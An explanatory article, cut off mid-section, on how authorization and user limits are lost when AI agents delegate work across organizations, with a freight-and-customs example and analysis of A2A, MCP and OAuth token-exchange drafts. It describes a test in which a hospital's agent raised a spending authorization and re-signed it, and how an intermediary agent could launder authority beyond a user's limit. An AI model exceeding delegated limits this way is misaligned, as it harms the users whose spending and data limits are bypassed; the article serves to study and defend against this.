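# Transitive trust when AI agents call agents run by other organizations

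## What the receiving organization has to decide

Trust is transitive when A trusts C because A trusts B and B trusts C. Computer security researchers have argued about transitive trust since at least the 1990s. The problem now also arises with AI agents, because one organization's agent can ask another organization's agent to do part of a job, and that agent can pass some of the work to a third organization's agent. The last organization in the chain hears only from the one directly before it, though the person who wanted the work done may be two companies away.

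An AI agent here is software that uses a language model to choose and take actions, such as placing an order or querying a database. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts agents with older software, in which a button click or completed form clearly records what the user permitted. An agent often has to work out the limits of its permission from instructions in ordinary language.

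Suppose Maya, an employee of the manufacturer Alder, tells her purchasing agent to ship order 4471, to spend at most $2,000 including duties, to share only that order's shipping record, and to ask her before changing the delivery address. Alder's agent calls an agent run by Birch, a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other companies. The goods have to cross a border, so Birch's agent calls an agent run by Cedar, a customs broker. Birch has a standing account at Cedar, through which it can commit up to $50,000 for any of its clients.

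Cedar receives a valid Birch credential and a text request to clear a shipment. The call includes nothing about Maya, her $2,000 limit, the restriction on records or the delivery address. If Birch's agent asked Cedar to commit $6,000, the request would be far below the limit on Birch's account, and Cedar could not tell that it was three times what Maya allowed. This could happen without any dishonesty, for example if Birch's agent left out Maya's conditions when it wrote its request.

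### Identity, permission and tokens

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three trust domains, meaning that each organization sets the identity and permission rules for its own systems. When a request arrives, the receiving organization has to authenticate the caller, which establishes who is making the request, and separately authorize the request, which determines whether that party may do what it asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that success at one does not settle the other, since an agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a specific request. Cedar can be quite certain that Birch's agent is calling and still not know whether anyone at Alder agreed to the charge.

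Online services mostly handle permission with access tokens, credentials that a service accepts as evidence of permission to use it. An authorization server issues the tokens for its trust domain. Birch's agent might identify itself to Cedar's authorization server, receive a token, and attach it to each request. The token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "file customs entries". These names have no universal meaning, because *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the internet standard for trading one token for another, lets each service define its own. Many access tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that such tokens do not prove the caller's identity.

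Digital signatures give the receiver something firmer to check. The signer keeps a private key secret and can give anyone the matching public key. The private key produces the signature and the public key verifies it, so a receiver can check a signature that it could not have made. Software can authenticate itself the same way. Lecture slides by Guttman, Thayer and colleagues (2002) describe a party showing that it knows the private key that matches a certified public key. The slides' other option is a secret key that both sides share. That also keeps strangers out, but anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one.

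A signed token is a small record with a signature over its contents. Each statement in it is called a claim, for example that the user is Maya or that the token expires at noon. If someone edits a claim, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows whose key signed the claims and that they arrived unaltered, but not that they are true or that the signer was authorized to make them. Birch could sign a valid token claiming that Maya approved $6,000, whether or not she did.

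Tokens can also make it unclear who is acting. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within some defined context, and a service that accepts the token cannot tell A from B. When B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity, and the token can identify both. South finds that agents now often impersonate their users, so the agent's actions appear in logs as the user's own. According to NIST, a common cause is that people share their own credentials with their agents.

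Birch's call to Cedar fits neither pattern. Birch's agent presents Birch's credential and draws on Birch's account, and the call does not even include Maya's name, so Birch appears to Cedar to be acting on its own behalf.

### Why trust does not pass down the chain

Alder's business relationship with Birch, and Birch's with Cedar, do not establish that Alder can trust Cedar, even if each company trusts its direct partner. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue against this kind of inference. If it held, Birch could add to the parties that Alder trusts without Alder's consent, and perhaps without its knowledge. *Transitive Trust*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, also notes that the trusting party may not know about such additions, and adds that a network of these relationships is only as secure as its weakest link.

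In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) gives an example in which Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol, whose work for him has been excellent. But Carol did excellent work because she wanted to go out with Bob, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was right to trust Carol and was truthful with Alice, but it didn't follow that Alice could trust Carol. Birch could be in Bob's position if Cedar takes particular care over a client with a $50,000 account.

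The statement "Alder trusts Birch" is incomplete because it leaves out what Alder trusts Birch about. Christianson quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust one person to return a $10 loan but not a $10,000 loan, and another to return the $10,000 but not to look after a baby. In Christianson's formal definition, A trusts B about X if, whenever A believes that B says X, A also believes X. X stands for a limited class of statements, and trust about one class doesn't imply trust about another.

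Alder trusts Birch to arrange transport for order 4471 within $2,000, and Birch trusts Cedar to file accurate customs declarations. Together, these don't imply that Alder trusts Cedar to hold its shipping records. Alder would also have to trust Birch to choose who receives those records, which is a larger grant of trust. The model in ITU's *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017) allows for this distinction by separating functional trust, which is built on direct dealings, from referral trust.

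The inference can fail even when everyone is talking about the same X. Christianson tries to prove that trust carries over and then shows where the proof fails. Alice hears something from Carol. She reasons that Bob would believe it because he trusts Carol, and that she should believe it too because she trusts Bob's judgment. But Alice is guessing how Bob would interpret the message. In the counterexample, Carol holds a backup of Bob's cryptographic key and asks Alice to pass on a message that appears to contain it. Bob knows from a prior arrangement that the message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice doesn't know about the arrangement, so she draws the wrong conclusion. Birch and Cedar could easily have similar conventions. For example, "usual terms" might mean "charge the standing account" to them but not to Alder.

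Reliance, however, does pass down the chain. If Alder relies on Birch and Birch relies on Cedar, then Alder relies on Cedar, even if no one at Alder has heard of it. Christianson points out that reliance need not involve the same risk, because Alice may be able to check the work herself. No company can check everything, and a firm has to trust someone to get its goods through customs. But evidence that a company can check reduces how much it must take on trust.

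Cedar has a version of this problem in the opposite direction. It trusts Birch to pay its bills, and Birch presumably trusts Alder to send genuine orders, but Cedar can't tell from this what Maya approved. South uses "transitive trust" for this receiving side of the problem, where the service at the end of a chain needs to verify the whole path of delegation back to the original user, not just the last agent.

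### What Cedar needs to know

South frames the receiver's problem as a single question, whether this agent may perform this action on behalf of this entity at this time. In practice the question has several parts, and *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a problem statement submitted to the internet standards body IETF, divides it similarly. Cedar needs to know which agent is calling, which organization runs it, for whom it acts, what that person allowed, and which restrictions came with the task. It also needs to know which party it is trusting for each answer.

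| Question | What Cedar has when Birch's agent calls | Whose word supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is calling? | A valid credential | Cedar's own check, plus Birch's care in guarding the credential |
| Which organization runs it? | Birch, the account holder | Cedar's account records |
| For whom does it act? | At most, a client's name in the text | Birch's agent |
| What did that person allow? | No evidence | Nobody's |
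| Which restrictions came along? | None of Maya's | Nobody's |

The valid credential answers the questions in the top two rows well, but not the rest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction: binding an identity to an agent establishes who acts on whose behalf, while delegation has to limit the authority that the agent receives. Birch's $50,000 does not answer the remaining questions either, because it is a standing permission, meaning authority that Birch itself holds whatever job it is doing. Treating that permission as evidence of Maya's authority would make authority laundering possible, in which a requester uses an agent with broader permissions to do something the requester could not have done directly.

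The last column can matter even when every other cell is filled. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a test workflow in which a medical reimbursement claim passed from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's, then to an insurer's. Each agent signed its requests with its own private key. A separate record of what the patient's side had authorized travelled with the claim, secured with a secret key that the participating agents shared.

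The researchers then had the hospital's agent tamper with an authorization. It raised the limit from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recomputed the protection with the shared key, and signed a new request with its own legitimate key. The insurer's agent accepted the request as authentic and the altered authorization as intact. The authorization appeared well protected, but the insurer's agent was still relying on the hospital to report truthfully what the patient's side allowed.

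The same prototype rejected 14 of 15 other manipulations by weaker attackers, including impersonated senders and replayed requests. The exception came in an isolated test of the component that checks the delegation path, where the researchers expanded the authority passed to the hospital to include approving reimbursements. The component checked the order of the participants and the final destination, but didn't compare the permissions at each step with those at the step before. This was one synthetic workflow with a fixed path, so the result can't be used to estimate how often deployed systems fail this way. It does show that the insurer can check the caller, the path and the integrity of the record and still end up with the wrong spending limit.

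### The same job inside one company

Suppose that Alder had its own freight and customs departments, each with an agent. Maya's purchasing agent calls the freight agent, which calls the customs agent. One authorization server issues tokens to all three. It can look Maya up in the staff directory, it has a record of each agent, and a scope means the same thing in every department. An administrator can attach the $2,000 limit to order 4471 and require every agent to respect it. If the freight agent asks for $6,000 anyway, the customs agent can check the request against Alder's records. If the departments disagree, a manager responsible for both can settle it.

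None of that happens automatically, and a careless administrator could give the freight agent the same kind of blanket $50,000 permission, but one organization can fix the problem. South describes the arrangement with a shared identity provider, consistent policies and central management of consent as well understood, at least for a single agent using several internal tools. The serious gaps, according to South, arise when agents cross into other trust domains or delegate to other agents. Current work often starts with the easier case of agents inside one organization. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST's planned demonstration project on agent identity will focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the organization controls and can observe both the agents and the systems they use.

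Companies have handed work to one another for centuries. One reason agents make this harder, according to another draft submitted to the IETF, is that people rarely delegate authority through several organizations in a row, while agents do so routinely, and that existing mechanisms assume either a single domain or a relationship that the parties set up beforehand. Alder and Cedar have no such relationship. Cedar cannot search Alder's staff directory for Maya, Alder's administrator cannot set a limit on Cedar's systems, and the two have no "lowest common boss", in Christianson's phrase, to settle a dispute between them.

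## How agent protocols identify the caller and the user

Birch's agent and Cedar's agent need a common format for requests and replies, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June. Its developers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and in August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts several related standards. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports support from more than 150 organizations and about 25,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those figures measure interest in A2A, but not how many companies let outside agents use it to file documents or spend money.

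A2A is designed for callers that can't see inside the agents they call, so Birch doesn't learn which model or tools Cedar's agent uses. The A2A specification leaves identity to the web connection that carries the messages. A message has fields for its ID, its sender's role and its content, but none for the person who requested the work.

### A call from Birch to Cedar

Birch's agent starts by fetching Cedar's Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's skills, network addresses and login requirements. Cedar normally publishes the card at a fixed path on its own domain, but Birch could also get it from a directory or use a stored copy. Birch's software should check the web certificate for Cedar's domain, and Cedar can also sign the card. A2A requires a card from the agent that receives work but not from the one that requests it, so at this point Cedar knows almost nothing about Birch.

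The card's security schemes tell Birch what kind of credential to bring. A2A allows five kinds:

- an API key, which is a secret string that Cedar issues to a customer
- a standard web login with a password or bearer token
- OAuth 2.0, the common framework for issuing access tokens
- OpenID Connect, which adds a signed statement about a user's login
- mutual TLS, in which both ends of the connection present certificates

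Birch has to obtain the credential outside A2A. Cedar's staff might give Birch a key when it opens its account, or Birch's agent might request a token from Cedar's authorization server. The agent then attaches the credential to every request, usually in an HTTP header, which is a labelled line sent before the message. The credential determines what Cedar learns.

| Credential | What Cedar learns about the caller | What Cedar learns about a user |
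|---|---|---|
| API key | The account that the key belongs to | Nothing |
| Password or bearer token | The account name, or whatever the token states | Only what the token states |
| Mutual TLS certificate | The name in the certificate | Normally nothing |
| OAuth token that the client gets for itself | The registered client | Nothing |
| OAuth token that a user approves | The registered client | Who logged in at Cedar's authorization server |
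| OpenID Connect login | The client that requested the login | The user's identity at a login provider that Cedar accepts |

The methods that give Cedar dependable information about a person require that person to log in through a service Cedar accepts. Maya has no account at Cedar and may never have heard of the company. The account belongs to Birch, so Birch's agent would probably log in as itself. If a Birch employee logged in instead, the token would identify the employee rather than Maya, who set the $2,000 limit.

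Birch's agent can now send its message. Each message states a role, either "user" or "agent". "User" means only that the message came from the client, so Birch's agent would write to Cedar as "user". Cedar's agent can answer at once or open a task, the record that A2A uses to track a job. It gives the task a new ID. Birch already has a task open for Alder under a different ID, and A2A doesn't require Birch to mention it.

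### What the receiving agent must check

A2A requires Cedar to authenticate every request. Section 13.1 of the specification also requires an authorization check on every operation, whether the caller is sending a message or reading, listing, canceling or following a task. Cedar must make this check before it runs any database query that could reveal someone else's tasks. It should give the same response for a task the caller isn't allowed to see as for one that doesn't exist, so that nobody can find tasks by guessing IDs.

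These are sensible rules, but the specification lets each agent decide where to draw the boundaries. Cedar could draw them around individual users, roles, projects or whole organizations. Cedar would still comply with section 13.1 if it let anyone with Birch's credential see every task on Birch's account. An agent that Birch runs for a different client could then read the shipping record for order 4471, which Maya presumably wouldn't want.

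Section 7.5 leaves Cedar just as free to decide whether to authorize the work itself. Cedar may consider the requested skill, the actions involved, its data policies and the token's scopes. Scopes can be very broad. *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for its implementation, lists two OAuth scopes for cancelling a task. The caller needs one of them, and neither is specific to a task or a user.

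### A request does not name the skill it wants

Suppose Cedar's card lists two skills, estimating duties and filing customs entries, and requires a special scope for filing. Birch's agent writes, "Please get order 4471 through customs on the usual terms." Cedar can't look up which skill this request invokes, because A2A has no field for naming the skill.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out this omission. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps its tools could fill, but the list of fields in version 1.0 confirms the omission. Besides its ID, role and content, a message can carry a task ID, a context ID that groups related tasks, references to other tasks, a list of extensions and general metadata. Skills appear only on the Agent Card. Section 7.5 therefore suggests that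 Cedar consider the requested skill even though Birch has no standard way to state it.

This makes it hard for a policy engine, the software that compares requests with an organization's rules, to apply a rule like "Birch may estimate duties but not file entries". Such a rule works well if each request names the task, but here the request is free text. A message can also contain structured data, but A2A gives that data no standard meaning. Cedar's language model therefore has to infer the skill first, and the policy engine then applies the rule to the model's interpretation of words the caller chose.

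Cedar can apply its rules later, when its agent calls an internal tool with a name such as "submit entry". AGNTCY's existing policies work this way. An administrator lists the tools that an agent may use and can mark some of them as needing a person's approval. This check would catch an attempt to file without permission, although Cedar's agent might already have taken several steps on a job it should have refused. It wouldn't catch a breach of Maya's limit, because the tool's name doesn't show what Maya allowed.

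### Extensions can add the missing fields

A2A lets developers add structured data through extensions. Cedar's agent declares on its card which extensions it supports. Birch's agent activates one in a header and puts the data in the message's metadata. AGNTCY sketches an extension, not yet registered, that would state the intended skill, the actions and the resources affected, such as "file an entry" and "order 4471".

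A2A's guide to extensions states that an extension must not bypass an agent's primary security controls, and that agents should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted. AGNTCY concludes that a declared operation may only narrow what the caller could already do. Otherwise, a caller could give itself permissions by declaring them. If Birch declares that it wants only a duty estimate, Cedar can enforce that limit by refusing to file. If Birch declares that it may spend $60,000, Cedar still has to apply the account's $50,000 limit.

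An extension could carry Maya's $2,000 limit to Cedar in the same way, but only the receiving agent can mark an extension as required. If Birch's agent sends an optional extension that Cedar's agent doesn't support, Cedar's agent should ignore it and continue with the job. Birch's agent could avoid this by checking Cedar's card first and refusing to send the job if the extension is missing. Without that check, the limit might be lost without Birch's agent detecting it. Even when the limit arrives, Cedar has only Birch's claim that Maya set it.

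### A paused task can ask a person for permission

An agent may discover partway through a job that it needs permission it doesn't have. Version 1.0 has a task state for this, TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED. The specification's list of states describes it as "authentication is required to proceed", but section 7.6 gives it a wider use. An agent can enter the state because it needs an access token for another service or a person's approval for a destructive action.

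Suppose Cedar's rules require approval before its agent changes a delivery address, and the agent finds that order 4471 needs a different one. The agent moves its task to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and attaches a message explaining what it wants to do. Birch's agent is the client, so Birch is responsible for resolving the request. Birch's agent can negotiate, refuse, ask a person or another service, or supply the permission itself. Because it is also working on a task for Alder, section 7.6.2 also lets it move that task into the same state and pass the question to Alder's agent, which asks Maya.

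A2A recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that asked for them, over a secure connection outside the chain of messages. Ghumare warns in the second part of the guide that if credentials travel back through the chain, every agent along the way can read them. If organizations send them that way anyway, the specification recommends encrypting sensitive credentials and binding each one to the requesting agent so that nobody else can use it. Once Cedar's agent has the credential, it can resume work without another message from Birch.

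This is the closest thing in A2A to what Maya asked for in her rule about addresses. But Birch's agent doesn't have to pass the question up, and if Birch approves the change itself, Cedar can't tell from the protocol that Maya never saw it. Each agent also writes its own explanation when it passes the request on, so Maya might approve a vague or inaccurate version. Finally, Cedar's agent has to recognize that it needs permission. A $6,000 charge wouldn't trigger a pause, because it is well within Birch's standing permission.

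The bigger difficulty is that version 1.0 doesn't define what Maya's "yes" permits. The project's working draft makes this omission explicit in a new section, 7.6.4. As AGNTCY quotes it, A2A does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the decision. Entering the paused state doesn't authorize anything by itself. An agent also may not assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task, unless its own implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension establishes that it does.

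AGNTCY regards the omission as deliberate, which fits A2A's general policy of leaving authorization to each agent. A common definition would also be hard to write, because it would need a standard name for the approved operation, which A2A requests don't have, and agreement about whose credentials Cedar must accept. Without one, Maya may think she approved one address change while Cedar's agent treats her answer as permission to change the address whenever customs asks. A2A has no standard message for withdrawing the approval. Her agent can ask to cancel the task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

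AGNTCY proposes to fix this with a signed authorization that names the approver, the agents in the chain, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time, but it does not issue these yet. *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026), from the software company DSR Corporation, suggests using verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a receiver can check for itself. Either format could make Maya's answer more precise, provided that Cedar recognizes the signer and both sides give the named action the same meaning.

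### The Model Context Protocol ties each token to one service

Cedar could instead offer customs filing as a tool that outside agents call directly using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP request names the tool, so a policy engine at Cedar would have a specific tool name to check.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional, but it has detailed rules for services that use it over the web. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), revised on July 28, requires a client to name the server it intends to use, both when it requests authorization and when it collects the token. The server must check that the token was meant for it, and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". If the server needs help from a second service, MCP's *Security Considerations* requires it to get a separate token from that service's authorization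 server.

Suppose Birch runs an MCP server, and Maya logs in and approves a token that lets Alder's agent use it. When Birch calls Cedar, it isn't allowed to forward that token, because Cedar, or a thief who broke into Cedar, could use it to act as Maya at Birch. Birch instead gets a new token from Cedar's authorization server. By default, that token identifies only Birch, so it carries no evidence that Maya was involved. Token exchange is one way for Birch to get a new token that still refers to her.

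MCP is more precise than A2A about missing permissions. If a token doesn't cover an operation, the server should return an error listing the scopes it needs. The client can then request a new token with those scopes plus the ones it requested before. The error identifies the missing permission, but only in that server's vocabulary. Scopes can also accumulate over a long job, and a scope like "file customs entries" doesn't include a $2,000 limit unless Cedar has defined a scope with that limit. The procedure involves only one client and one server, and MCP's core authorization rules don't provide for passing a permission request along a chain of companies to Maya.

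The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice. Several of them matter more once agents deal with many organizations. For example, a client must keep the credentials it gets from each authorization server separate. When an authorization response includes the issuing server's name, the client must also check that this is the server it meant to use.

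### A web address can stand in for registration

An OAuth client normally has to register before it requests tokens. That suits Birch and Cedar, which already do business together, but works badly for an agent that finds a new customs broker in the middle of a job. Someone would have to register the agent at the broker's authorization server and manage its credentials, then do the same for every new partner.

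Client ID Metadata Documents avoid this by using a web address as the client's identifier. Birch publishes a file at an address on its domain. The file lists the agent's name, the same address, and the places where an authorization server may send its responses. When Birch's agent gives this address to Cedar's authorization server, the server fetches the file. It must check that the identifier in the file matches the address exactly and that the response would go to one of the listed places. The file can also include a key for verifying the agent's identity. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), clients should use an existing registration if they have one and a metadata document if they don't. The older method, in which an unknown client registers itself automatically, remains only for compatibility.

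With this method, trust "flows from the client's domain, not prior registration", according to the original Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal. Cedar learns only that whoever controls Birch's domain published this description of the agent. Anyone can buy a domain, so Cedar still has to decide whether to deal with the owner. The proof is weaker when the agent runs on a person's own computer and has no key, like the client in MCP's sample document, because another program on the same machine could present the same address and collect the response.

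The file also describes software, not a person. In MCP's standard procedure, the user still has to log in at the authorization server and approve the client. So the method could identify Birch's agent to a broker it had never used, but it wouldn't identify Maya. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), isn't final either. Its latest version, published in July, is an Internet-Draft, the IETF's name for a working document that can still change.

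### Two drafts that would identify both the agent and the user

Two other Internet-Drafts deal with agents more generally. AI-Auth, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), proposes combining existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software with its own cryptographic identity, and uses OAuth for permission. When a user approves the agent, the access token can identify the agent as the client and the user as the person it acts for. An agent acting on its own behalf gets a token that doesn't identify a user. Cedar could at least tell from the token whether Birch's agent was acting for a user, which it can't tell from an API key alone.

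*AAuth-Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a larger change. Each agent has its own signing key and signs its web requests, so it doesn't need to register with every service it calls. Someone who copied a token from Cedar's logs couldn't use it without the agent's key. A separate server represents the user and can approve access or supply facts about that user. Maya's approval could therefore come from a server her side chose instead of a login page at Cedar.

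AAuth would therefore address more of what is missing from Birch's call, but Cedar would have to support new software, whereas AI-Auth could reuse systems that many companies already run. No one is required to adopt either draft, and the July version of AAuth expires on January 5, 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Even with both in place, Cedar would have to decide whether to accept a statement about Maya from a server it doesn't control.

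## Carrying a user's authorization across organizations with OAuth

When Birch's agent calls Cedar with its own credential, nothing in the call comes from Maya or her employer. With OAuth, one company's authorization server can sign a statement for the next company's server that can name Maya, the agent acting for her, and what the agent may do. This method builds on token exchange.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

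In the standard by Jones and colleagues, a client requesting a new token must send a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf it is making the request. It may add an actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token. It can also name the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs. If Alder's purchasing agent makes the request, the subject token comes from Maya's login and the actor token is the agent's own credential.

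The new token normally keeps Maya as its subject, in the "sub" claim. If the server records the delegation, it adds an "act" (actor) claim that identifies the agent acting for her. In the standard's example without an actor token, the new token names only the user, so the client impersonates the user. Maya's original token can also contain a "may_act" claim naming who may act for her, which would let Alder's server refuse an exchange by any other agent.

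When one agent passes a job to another, the next token exchange can nest the old "act" claim inside a new one. The outermost claim names the current actor, and the innermost names the earliest. When deciding whether to allow a request, the receiver must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

The standard barely explains this rule, but the design of the claim suggests two reasons. First, an "act" entry only identifies an actor. It has no expiry time or audience of its own, so an entry for Alder's agent doesn't show what that agent could do or whether its permission is still valid. Second, the earlier actors don't sign their entries. Whoever issues the latest token signs all of it, including any history it chose to copy. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, points out that the receiver still depends on that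 issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. If Cedar gave better treatment to requests that had passed through Alder, a dishonest issuer could add Alder's name.

### From Alder to Birch in six steps

Token exchange specifies how to request a token, but not which companies accept each other's tokens or on what terms. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for carrying authorization from one company to another. The client uses token exchange at its own company to get an authorization grant, a short-lived signed statement, and then presents the grant to the other company to get an access token.

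Before accepting a grant, Birch needs Alder's public key and a policy that lets Alder's server issue grants. It also needs a way to match Maya to a user or account in its own records, because its server must refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject. If Birch requires clients to authenticate, Alder's agent must be registered with Birch. The two companies must also agree on what any scope or limit in the grant means.

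Once Maya has logged in at Alder and her agent holds a token for her, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Alder's agent finds the address of Birch's authorization server, either from information that Birch's freight service publishes or from a list that Alder keeps.
2. The agent sends Maya's token to Alder's own authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to Birch's server.
3. Alder's server checks the request against its policy and returns a signed grant.
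4. The agent presents the grant to Birch's authorization server.
5. Birch's server checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time, identifies Maya, and returns an access token.
6. The agent uses the access token to call Birch's freight service.

Here is what the tokens might contain. The names, scopes and spending limit are invented, but the 60-second lifetimes match those in the draft's examples.

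| Field | Maya's token at Alder | Alder's grant for Birch | Birch's access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer ("iss"), which signs it | Alder's authorization server | Alder's authorization server | Birch's authorization server |
| Audience ("aud"), which checks it | Alder's authorization server | Birch's authorization server | Birch's freight service |
| Subject ("sub") | maya@alder.example | maya@alder.example | alder-user-17 |
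| Actor ("act") | None | purchasing-agent | purchasing-agent |
| Scope | orders.edit freight.book | freight.book | freight.book |
| Spending limit | None | $2,000, order 4471 | $2,000, order 4471 |
| Lifetime | 1 hour | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

This version assumes a grant with more information than the draft's sample, which contains only the issuer, subject, audience, time of issue and expiry time. Birch could learn from a grant like the sample that the request was on Maya's behalf, but not what she had authorized or that an agent was involved.

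The spending limit is the hardest row to fill in. The draft doesn't define a claim for it, so Alder and Birch would have to invent one. Alder's authorization server would also need to receive the limit, but Maya gave it only to her agent, in ordinary language. Alder could build software that records her instructions with the server, or let the agent supply the limit when requesting the grant. In the second case, the server would sign the agent's interpretation of what Maya said.

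Alder's authorization server can also get the access token from Birch and pass it to the agent. This would help if the agent couldn't reach Birch's server over the network, or if Birch didn't want to register every agent that Alder runs.

### Either authorization server can rewrite the claims

In the table, Maya's email address becomes "alder-user-17" when Birch issues its token. Schwenkschuster and colleagues call this claims transcription. Alder's server may add, change or remove claims when it writes the grant, and Birch's server may do the same when it writes the access token.

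There are good reasons to allow this. The same person can have different identifiers at two companies, so one of the servers has to translate. A server may also want to withhold private information. In one of the draft's examples, a bank sends a payment company a customer's $10,000 transaction limit but not the customer's "premium" account type. Servers can also narrow scopes, such as by dropping "write" and "admin" for a developer who only needs to read. When a client requests scopes, the server should check that they don't exceed what the client's existing token allows.

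Birch can't distinguish a helpful edit from a careless one because it never sees Maya's original token and so can't compare it with the grant. If Alder's server left out the $2,000 limit because someone had classified it as internal information, the grant would still pass every check. The draft also doesn't define a format for rewritten claims, and even a scope that both companies recognize could mean different things to them.

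Birch can verify that Alder's server signed this grant for Birch, that the grant hasn't expired and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. If the agent authenticates, Birch can also verify which registered client is calling. But it has to take Alder's word that Maya logged in, that this agent is acting for her, and that the scope and limit match what she wanted. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, therefore slightly overstates what the second domain learns by writing that it now knows who authorized the request and what they were allowed to do.

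Birch can probably rely on what Alder says Maya may do. Alder employs her, decides what she may buy and pays for it, so there is no better authority on her permissions. If Alder's server makes a mistake, Birch has a signed record of what Alder told it.

### Safeguards against stolen and misused grants

By default the grant is a bearer token, so a thief could try to exchange it for access at Birch. Schwenkschuster and colleagues therefore include several safeguards, though many are only recommended.

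The grant must name Birch's authorization server as its audience. This stops a client from presenting an ordinary access token as a grant. The draft permits several audiences but recommends only one. If Alder's grant also named Cedar's server, Birch's server could present it there and get access in Maya's name.

A short lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen grant, and a single-use rule stops anyone from using it again. Birch's server can enforce both. However, single use prevents a client from presenting an unexpired grant again when its access token runs out, which the draft otherwise allows.

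Client authentication lets Alder's server check that the agent is entitled to use Maya's token before it issues a grant. Without that check, someone who stole her token inside Alder could also use it to get into Birch. Client authentication also lets Birch's server check that whoever presents the grant is a client it knows.

Proof of key possession makes a copied token useless to anyone without the matching private key. Birch's server ties the access token to the agent's public key, and the agent must prove that it holds the private key whenever it uses the token. If Alder's server collects the token for the agent, it first checks that the agent has the key, then identifies the key to Birch in the grant. According to the draft, most access tokens in use are still bearer tokens.

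Finally, Birch's server should not give Alder's agent a refresh token, which is a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens. The agent could use it to keep renewing its access at Birch after Maya had logged out or Alder had revoked her permission. Without a refresh token, the agent has to return to Alder's server for a new grant once the old one is unusable. Alder can then refuse, although any access token Birch has already issued can still work until it expires. An agent handling a three-week shipment might have to request a new grant many times.

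### What is lost between Birch and Cedar

For longer chains, the draft repeats the same procedure at every boundary. Birch's freight agent takes the access token it received from Alder's agent to Birch's authorization server, which issues a grant for Cedar's server. If Birch keeps as much information as it can, the main fields of the new grant might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.birch.example",
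  "aud": "https://auth.cedar.example",
  "sub": "alder-user-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "birch-freight-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "alder-purchasing-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "customs.file",
  "spending_limit": "2000 USD"
}
```

This is much better than a bare Birch credential, because Cedar can see that a user is involved, that the request passed through Alder's agent, and that there is a limit. But only Birch's server signed this information, so Cedar has no signature from Alder. Alder's grant is the one document in which Alder vouched for Maya to another company, but Birch can't usefully forward it. The grant names Birch's server as its only audience, which prevents Birch from misusing it but also means that Cedar's server would have to reject it.

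The token Cedar issues may not identify Maya. Cedar's server must refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject, and it may not recognize "alder-user-17", which comes from Birch's customer records. Birch could ask Cedar to set up an account for Maya, but it would be easier for Birch to name itself as the subject, since it already has an account. Cedar would then accept the grant, and the token would look much as if Birch were acting for itself. Alder's agent might still appear in the nested "act" claim, but Cedar is not allowed to base its access decision on that.

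The spending limit is no safer, because Birch's server could raise it and sign the higher number, much as the hospital's agent did in the experiment by Donno and colleagues. Cedar is in a weaker position than Birch was, because Alder was vouching to Birch for its own employee, while Birch is vouching to Cedar for another organization's. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to validate the path a request has taken.

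A revocation may not reach Cedar either. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange doesn't create a tight link between the old token and the new one. Whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the implementation. If Alder revoked Maya's permission after Birch's agent had its token for Cedar, that token could keep working until it expired.

### ID-JAG relies on a shared identity provider

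The chaining draft leaves many details for companies to work out between themselves, including the contents of the grant and how the receiver recognizes the user. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) fills in these details for one common situation. Its grant, known as ID-JAG, is for applications that already use the same identity provider for single sign-on, which lets a person log in once and use many applications.

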